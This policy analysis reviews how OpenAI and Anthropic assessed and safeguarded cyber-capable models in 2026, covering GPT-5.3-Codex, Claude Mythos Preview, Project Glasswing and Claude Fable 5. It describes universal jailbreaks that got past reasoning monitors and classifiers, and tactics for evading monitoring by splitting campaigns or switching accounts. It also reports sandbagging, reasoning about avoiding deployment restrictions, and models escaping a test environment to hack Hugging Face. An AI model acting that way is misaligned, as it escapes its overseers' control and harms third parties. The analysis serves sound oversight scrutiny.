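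OpenAI's red teams began testing in December with GPT-5.2-thinking and finished in January with GPT-5.2-Codex, but never attacked GPT-5.3-Codex. During the testing, OpenAI changed the monitor's settings several times and revised its policy on what counts as high-risk. OpenAI thought that switching to GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to change the results much. That is plausible for the monitor, which is a separate system, but less convincing for the safeguards as a whole, because each model has its own refusal training and the same jailbreak can give an attacker more help from a more capable model.

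OpenAI also released the model before fixing everything the testers had found. It decided that the remaining jailbreaks did not justify a delay, given their nature and the other safeguards around the monitor, and promised to fix them later.

### Was the risk "sufficiently minimized"?

OpenAI accepted that people might find new universal jailbreaks after release. It considered this risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, monitoring and enforcement would still apply to anyone who found one, and rapid repairs and a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, would deal with any that became public. It had made almost the same argument about ChatGPT agent.

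The claim that jailbreaks are hard to find doesn't fit the attackers OpenAI chose to focus on, who run long campaigns with custom tools. These attackers are skilled and organised, so the relevant evidence is how long the best testers took to find a jailbreak, and a group that spends months on an espionage operation can spare ten hours. The claim is more convincing for beginners, but they are also less able to turn the model's help into a severe attack.

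Enforcement after a successful jailbreak is also weaker than it looks. The red team's universal jailbreaks worked by getting past the reasoning monitor, and alerts from the same monitor trigger account reviews, so someone with a reliable jailbreak may avoid both the monitor and the review. OpenAI still has some protection, because failed attempts to find a jailbreak can produce strikes, and its threat intelligence staff also investigate attackers on their own initiative. But an attacker could develop the jailbreak on one account and use it on another, and that protection would then depend heavily on how well OpenAI recognises returning users.

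Bug bounties and quick repairs help against jailbreaks that people publish, but a spy or criminal would keep an effective jailbreak secret. OpenAI also gave no figure for how long a repair takes, and hackers can do serious damage within hours.

#### Which claim carries the argument

The Preparedness Framework lists three claims that OpenAI can make against misuse: that users can't get the dangerous help (robustness), that monitoring catches them before the harm becomes unacceptable (usage monitoring), or that the people with access won't cause severe harm (trust-based access). One solid claim can be enough.

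For GPT-5.3-Codex, robustness was doubtful because testers had found several universal jailbreaks, and trust-based access could not cover users who only had to log in. The argument therefore rested mainly on usage monitoring. OpenAI published the monitor's accuracy but not how quickly it stops attackers or how many it misses. In its framework, OpenAI suggests ways to find out, such as measuring how fast staff respond to alerts and having red-teamers try to open accounts without detection, but it published no results of this kind. It also calls for a minimum standard for each safeguard, but the only one in the public summary is 90% recall for the topical classifier.

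OpenAI was open about the weak points and listed six remaining risks:

| Remaining risk | Published evidence on its size |
|---|---|
| False alarms delay the detection of real attackers | 1.7 to 3.1 false alarms per true one on difficult cases, but nothing on live traffic or delays |
| An attacker gets trusted access | None |
| An attacker splits a campaign into steps that each look low-risk | None; OpenAI calls the problem "under-studied" |
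| Identity checks fail, or banned users return under new names | None |
| Experts disagree on borderline cases | No rate of disagreement |
| Someone finds a new universal jailbreak | Six complete and 14 partial ones from the red team, and one from the AI Security Institute |

Attackers can split a campaign into small steps, as they had done with Claude a few months earlier, and this doesn't require a jailbreak. If each step counts as low-risk, GPT-5.3-Codex is supposed to help, and there is nothing for the monitor to flag. Only account enforcement is then left to catch the attack, and OpenAI gave no evidence of how well it could do that.

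OpenAI's argument also assumes that nobody steals the model's weights. OpenAI described several kinds of security control, including limits on access and on data leaving its systems, but did not say which attackers they could withstand. The passage describing these controls names ChatGPT agent as the model they protect, so OpenAI had apparently reused the text from July 2025.

The public evidence supports a more modest conclusion than OpenAI's. The safeguards probably stop many casual misusers and hinder anyone who needs a lot of obviously dangerous help, but the public evidence doesn't show that they stop a skilled group with a private jailbreak. The internal report may contain better evidence, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group that relied on it.

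The release is easier to defend than the safeguard argument. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the hardest range scenarios and all of CyScenarioBench, so it may not have been able to run a severe attack even for someone who got past every safeguard. Weak safeguards leave less risk on a model that is probably below the High threshold than on one that is clearly above it. OpenAI did not combine this evidence of limited capability with its safeguard argument, or estimate how likely the model was to be High. The case is therefore a poor template for later models, for which uncertainty about capability would no longer help.

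### The dispute over internal use

Most of these safeguards protect against misuse by customers. OpenAI's staff also use its models, often giving them access to the company's code and systems. The worry there is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A model good at hacking might be able to switch off the monitoring meant to control it.

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not put such safeguards through the formal process for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, it said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had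 this ability.

#### What the policy says

The requirement itself has no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risk that a model that is both High and autonomous might get round OpenAI's controls. A reader could reasonably take that risk as the reason for the requirement rather than a limit on when it applies.

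OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. A separate table on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities in any tracked area. This could mean that OpenAI needs the report only when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. But the cyber requirement reads more naturally as applying to High capability alone, and OpenAI published its clarification only with the model that would have triggered the requirement.

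The framework also lets a developer meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. Even under the stricter reading of the disputed wording, OpenAI could therefore still have released the model if it had shown this.

OpenAI was not in a good position to do so. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

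OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber skills because it couldn't rule them out, but in the same document it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability.

#### Evidence on autonomy

Some of the evidence suggested that the model was more autonomous. OpenAI took the range results as a sign that it had improved at working independently over long periods, and CAISI had seen it make progress for tens of hours. In its announcement of Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day, OpenAI described models that could work autonomously "for hours or even days".

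But the framework's definition of long-range autonomy requires the model to be able to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without direction, including deceiving people if necessary, rather than just work for a long time. The model's failure on CyScenarioBench is evidence that it couldn't do this, and this is the best argument for OpenAI's position.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, reported mixed results for GPT-5.3-Codex. When explicitly told to sabotage another model's training, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and the setting was simple, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring. The model rarely deceived anyone unprompted, but it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases it wrote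 in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If a model may underperform on purpose, a low score on a substitute test for autonomy is weaker evidence of inability. Apollo noted that the gains in ability might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on inability.

#### The complaint under California law

The wording mattered because the framework was no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Within a week of the release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

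The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had rated the model High without putting the required misalignment safeguards in place. It said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also thought the wording was clear.

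OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests. The spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this result.

The complaint was a public accusation, and only the state could impose a penalty. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher objects that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release. Gallagher also considers the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. A company can also rewrite its framework, so even a clear rule binds it only until the next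 version.

#### How the dispute returned

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer use its February defence because these models clearly did have long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

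The attack shows how quickly an argument based on a lack of autonomy can become outdated, but not that OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the escapes did not trigger SB 53, and that OpenAI asked for an amendment to cover models still in training or evaluation. By then OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing the risk ratings that the framework promises, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

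*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's attorney general did sue OpenAI in November, but over the July attack and under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is true, OpenAI's internal monitoring could not be relied on to stop harm while it was happening, a weakness the company itself had described in February.

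## Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too risky for general release because of its hacking ability. Although it is a general-purpose model, it could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. By contrast, OpenAI's trusted access programme had let any logged-in user start and checked identities later.

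### A policy without a threshold for hacking

OpenAI had to change its argument once it could no longer rule out that a model was High. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had no such trigger for hacking. It set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and put "Cyber Operations" on a separate list of abilities to watch. The entry covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-days. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know where to set a threshold. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, because defenders could use the same skills. In the meantime, it would test its models, consult experts and consider tiered access or phased releases.

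Anthropic meant to settle the question in a later version of the policy, but it dropped the entry when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the Mythos announcement, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has none for hacking.

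Anthropic's policy requires regular reports on the risk from its models, but those reports only have to cover the four listed threats. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low for those four threats, but it gave no comparable verdict on hacking. It also noted that the policy had not required it to withhold the model, so its decision to limit access was more cautious than its own rules required.

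Anthropic presents its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice. The policy sets no threshold for cyber offence, the risk that led the company to withhold its most capable model. Anthropic covers that risk in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53 and which sorts models into tiers of cyber capability.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the old tests

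Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.6 generally available on 5 February 2026, the same day GPT-5.3-Codex was released. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company's cyber team tested the model and wrote up the findings, a second internal team criticised them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety level applied.

By then, Opus 4.6 had solved nearly everything in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and 66% of the tasks in CyberGym, a harder benchmark based on real flaws. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, quotes Anthropic's admission that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The critique objects that without a threshold or an informative test, Anthropic's decisions about cyber risk had become discretionary. This seems right, since a test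 can't rule out danger once a model passes it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for judging severe risks was breaking down.

Anthropic responded with more monitoring. According to Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company introduced six cybersecurity probes with that model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model works, which takes less compute than having a second model read all the text.

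One part of the inability argument lasted a few more weeks. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its success rate at writing exploits unaided was close to zero. This gap favours defenders, who can repair a flaw without exploiting it. The statement was accurate, but Opus 4.6 was no longer the best model Anthropic had. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

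### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview compares the two models on three tests. Some of the figures below appear only in its charts, and *Section 3*, an outside summary, lists them.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 challenges | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks, one attempt each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% |
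| Firefox 147 without the two most useful bugs, at least partial control | 7.6% | 85.2% |

Cybench can't distinguish between the models. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a general description, which is only part of what an attacker does.

The Firefox test measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Opus 4.6 had earlier found ways to crash the browser's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla had fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of these crashes and asked it to turn one into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model made five attempts from each group, 250 in total. Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 181 attempts and gained partial control in another 29.

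Almost all the full successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed these, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, but the share with full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The 72.4% figure therefore mostly measures how reliably the model recognised and exploited those two bugs, which may be enough for an attacker. Anthropic also left out the sandbox that normally confines a web page, so these exploits would not have taken over a user's computer.

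The evidence from current software is stronger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. For one browser, it combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies, each starting from a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, as well as several dozen other findings.

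Carlini and colleagues also describe something close to uplift for beginners, which inability arguments had to rule out. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote machine, left it running overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote from inside the company, without a count of failures or a comparison group.

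#### The private cyber ranges

Outside testers ran an early version of the model on private cyber ranges with ordinary weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. It was the first model to complete one of these ranges from start to finish. The task was to attack a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded from these results that the model could, by itself, attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defenders.

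The model failed a second range, which simulated the systems that run industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic fairly cited the industrial range as a limit on how large the improvement was, but the result offers little reassurance. The model failed under a fixed limit on how much text it could generate, and it was still improving as testers let it generate more, so an attacker who let it generate more text might get further.

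#### Who could check the results

More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed, so it could not describe them without helping attackers. For some of the flaws, it published cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of documents about them, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Readers can then confirm that Anthropic had the evidence in April. Security contractors had also reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model.

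These arrangements for outside checking are better than those most developers had offered for their capability claims, but they only help to establish that the model is dangerous. Anthropic published much less about whether the restrictions on it worked.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, such as searching their own code for flaws and testing their own systems.

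Anthropic's probes sorted partners' cyber activity into three categories:

- Prohibited use, which is almost never legitimate, such as writing a computer worm.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits.
- Dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, where most activity is legitimate.

The probes raised alerts but blocked nothing. Anthropic reasoned that it had chosen trusted defenders and that blocking would get in their way. A defender may well need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. For a future general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual use. For biology, it applied classifiers that block in real time even within this small group, exempting only approved users.

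### Restricted access as a safety argument

Restricting access is still a safeguard argument, but most of the weight moves from filters to users, and the evidence has to move with it. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer admits only organisations that will not misuse the model.
2. Nobody else can use their access, or find another way in.
3. The developer monitors how they use it and can intervene in time.
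4. Nobody steals the weights.

Jailbreaks, the main threat to GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, matter much less for Claude Mythos Preview because no cyber classifier blocks users' requests. But anyone who gains access can use nearly all of the model's capabilities.

#### Vetting

Anthropic described its partners as carefully vetted but did not publish its criteria or name most of the additional organisations. The best evidence for this claim is the list of launch partners, because large software companies have a lot to lose from misusing the model and need to find flaws in their own products.

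But vetting an organisation does not mean vetting everyone who works there. Anthropic did not publish how many people at each partner could use the model or what checks they went through. The risk also grows with the number of partners. If each organisation had a hypothetical 1% chance per year of a malicious insider or a stolen account, the chance of at least one such case in a given year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

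#### Access by outsiders

The second premise soon came into doubt when Bloomberg reported in late April that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Fortune (2026) relays that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used this access and guessed where the model was located. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to launch day and describes the group as users of a private Discord channel.

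The group apparently wanted to explore unreleased models, and Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment, but its statement did not confirm the details. It said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The accounts all rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

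If the report is accurate, the group got in through a supplier, which the vetting of Glasswing members would not have covered. It reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg wrote about it. A criminal group with the same access could have spent that time searching for zero-days, with no classifier to stop it.

#### Monitoring

The incident also casts doubt on the third premise. Probes check for dangerous content, which curious users may not produce. To catch them, Anthropic would have needed to notice that the wrong people were using the model.

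The alerts would be hard to interpret even if some users were hostile. Partners receive the model to look for vulnerabilities and develop exploits, so their normal work falls into two of the three categories that the probes flag. Someone who steals a partner's account and attacks another company may produce much the same alerts as the partner's own testers. To tell them apart, reviewers would have to find out whose software or network is involved. Anthropic's description of its cyber safeguards gives no figures on how many dangerous sessions the probes catch, how many alerts are false or how quickly staff respond.

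Customers' privacy arrangements can also limit safety monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from its later Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor safety, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page exempts some vetted customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would not store their data. They can keep that arrangement until Anthropic has a system that runs the checks on the customer's own infrastructure.

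#### Weight security

Restricting access does little to prevent theft of the weights. It probably makes theft a larger share of the remaining risk, because an attacker who can't sign up as a customer has more reason to steal the model.

In its assessment of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic said that its protections for Mythos Preview, including controls against weight theft, were at least as strong as those it had introduced with Opus 4 in 2025. As in 2025, Anthropic did not design these protections to stop states or sophisticated insiders.

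Anthropic's reason for excluding insiders depends on the threat being biological. The worry was that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak seemed a likelier cause of that than theft. For hacking, a single intelligence service with a stolen copy would be a serious problem. It already has skilled operators, targets and a motive, and would obviously want a model that finds zero-days in every major operating system. Anthropic's policy recommends security against much stronger attackers once a model could help create new biological weapons or fully automate research. It has no corresponding recommendation for a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, because it sets no threshold for hacking ability.

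There is no public evidence that anyone stole the weights of Mythos Preview, and little about how hard that would be. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a draft announcement of the model leaked that spring because someone had misconfigured the system that manages Anthropic's website. The leak shows that the company could make basic configuration errors around this model, but it is weak evidence about how hard the weights would be to steal, because weights have far better protection than blog posts.

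### The expansion in June

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was still not offering the model to everyone because a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which "we (and, to our knowledge, all other AI developers) have yet to develop".

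OpenAI had argued since February that its safeguards were sufficient to release a model with High cyber capability. Anthropic's statement did not directly contradict this, because it concerned models as capable as Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.3-Codex was probably weaker. But the statement is unusually useful evidence about the state of the field, because it came from a company that had worked on classifiers for years and had a commercial interest in selling its best model widely. It also set a standard for Anthropic itself, which made Claude Fable 5 generally available that summer.

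### The case for a head start

Anthropic shared the model mainly to give defenders a head start, the same reason OpenAI had given in February. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, not from training specifically to hack. Every leading developer is pursuing those improvements. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would only delay the danger, but defenders with access could use the delay to repair software.

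Fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes, is a precedent. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for securing open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, though they think attackers could have an advantage in the short term if developers are careless about releases.

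The value of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix and how many users install the fixes. Within two months, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Attackers also have reason to steal a list of these flaws while they remain unrepaired.

Publishing a fix also carries a risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it corrects. Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits, and a rival model with the same ability could do this before slower users update. Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, a flaw it reported on launch day would become public by 20 August at the latest. Users who had not installed the fix by then would lose their head start well before the 6 to 12 months had passed.

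Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores are poor evidence of equal ability when models are close to a benchmark's maximum, as the identical Cybench scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show. But if GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were similarly capable, restricting Mythos Preview protected less than Anthropic hoped.

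### Who is left out, and who decides

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. That understates the number of partners, but the largest of them already had some of the best security teams in the world. Hospitals, local governments and small businesses have fewer defenders, and few of them could use the model at launch.

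Anthropic can answer that everyone benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs widely used software. It chose the June partners on this basis, estimating that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good argument about flaws in shared software, but it doesn't cover the ordinary weaknesses that Mythos Preview exploited on the corporate range, which each organisation has to fix for itself. Organisations without access have to do that without the model. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 organisations had them after the June expansion.

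The other objection is that a private company decided who would get this advantage. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because its launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer its models through their cloud platforms. Organisations it turned down had no independent body to appeal to, and without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it treated similar applicants alike. Anthropic discussed the model with US officials and wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, which suggests that geography and politics also affect who gets access.

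It is less clear who else could have decided who got access in April 2026. Waiting for a public body to take over would have used up part of the head start, and releasing the model to everyone would have been fairer but more dangerous. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually be the best body to do such work.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Security professionals could now apply for the tier that suited their work. Anthropic still decided who qualified, and those it accepted could use the models with fewer requests blocked.

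## Claude Fable 5, a jailbreak and a government order, June and July 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model than Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, with new safeguards that it considered good enough. A week earlier, it had ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview for lack of robust safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the new safeguards within two days, and on 12 June a US government order led Anthropic to switch the new model off for all users.

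### One model in two forms

Anthropic released the new model under two names. Vetted defenders in Project Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have the safeguards against hacking, while the general public got Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers block requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry. Both have the same weights, so anyone who gets past all of Fable 5's safeguards has, in effect, Mythos 5.

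In the system card for the two models, Anthropic compares Mythos 5 without its safeguards to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had until then been Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw and gaining some control of memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
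| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox 147: full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

All three models are good at reproducing known flaws. Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at turning a flaw into an attack, and in the Firefox test it did so ten times as often.

The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model had yet completed the attack on a new version of that network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

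Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers of cyber risk, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one. Models in that tier give meaningful help with known attack techniques but still need people to complete large operations. Models in the upper tier run whole operations by themselves and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic added the new safeguards because of the test results, even though the model had not reached the upper tier. The company had also taken precautions beyond its threshold with Mythos Preview.

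### Handing requests to a weaker model

A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic to Fable 5. If it flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks from automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

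Anthropic (2026) explains in the card's introduction that the response to a block depends on the product. In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. API developers get a refusal by default but can opt in to having Opus 4.8 answer.

Anthropic already offered Opus 4.8 to everyone, with weaker cyber safeguards. If every dangerous request to Fable 5 is handed over to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 adds no further risk, so the classifiers only have to block access to any cyber capability it has beyond Opus 4.8's. Anthropic argued along these lines. Its classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber tests, so it concluded that Fable 5 gave no uplift over Opus 4.8 and published no separate capability scores for it.

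The safety argument for Fable 5 therefore depends on the one for Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That claim is too strong, because Opus 4.8 wrote a full Firefox exploit in 8.8% of attempts.

The cyber tests also included no attempt to evade the classifiers, so they only show how the safeguards respond to open requests. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic did not report how much of the exploit the model had finished by then.

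#### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. The classifiers sort requests much as the Glasswing probes did, but can also block them. According to examples that Anthropic published in July, they should block prohibited use. They should also block high-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, until Anthropic has better ways to give only known defenders access. They should allow much low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find, but block a large share of it as part of the safety margin. Any block on benign work, such as debugging or analysing logs, counts as a false alarm.

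The boundary between the two dual-use categories is hard to enforce. A search for vulnerabilities is high-risk if only Fable 5 could find them and low-risk if other models could too, but the request may look the same in both cases, and it may not be clear which category applies until the model has found something. The boundary also moves whenever another developer releases a better model. A wide margin is a crude but reasonable response.

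The handover makes the margin easier to tolerate, because a user whose harmless request is handed over still gets an answer from a good model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no handover.

### What the red teams found

Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

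At launch, Anthropic said that over 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak. The figure comes from a public bug bounty with Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests. Most of that evidence is indirect, because the participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, which works out to about 36 seconds per attempt. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. A private contest did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions worked. Anthropic acknowledged that participants could not automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

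Specialists at the AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably complete a long one. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks first.

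Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs had developed the method against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it. It also spent about five days using a technique from the AI Security Institute to look for a universal jailbreak and found none.

Other results looked better for Anthropic. 10a Labs failed to get the protected model to produce ransomware in about 20 hours. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. But the AI Security Institute got such answers within hours using its own jailbreak, so resistance to known jailbreaks does not reliably predict resistance to new ones.

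Anthropic's automated red-teamer could take up to 400 turns, split a task into pieces and start again after being blocked. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, both under their usual safeguards. Models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually do these tasks when nothing blocked them, so Fable 5's low score reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

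Overall, the evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than its predecessors. It gives less support to the idea that a universal jailbreak was far off, since the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a few days and Anthropic did not wait to see whether it would succeed.

### The order of 12 June

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that they said gave access to information useful in a cyberattack, and Amazon had told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the cyber capabilities of all leading models worried him. At least five other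 companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

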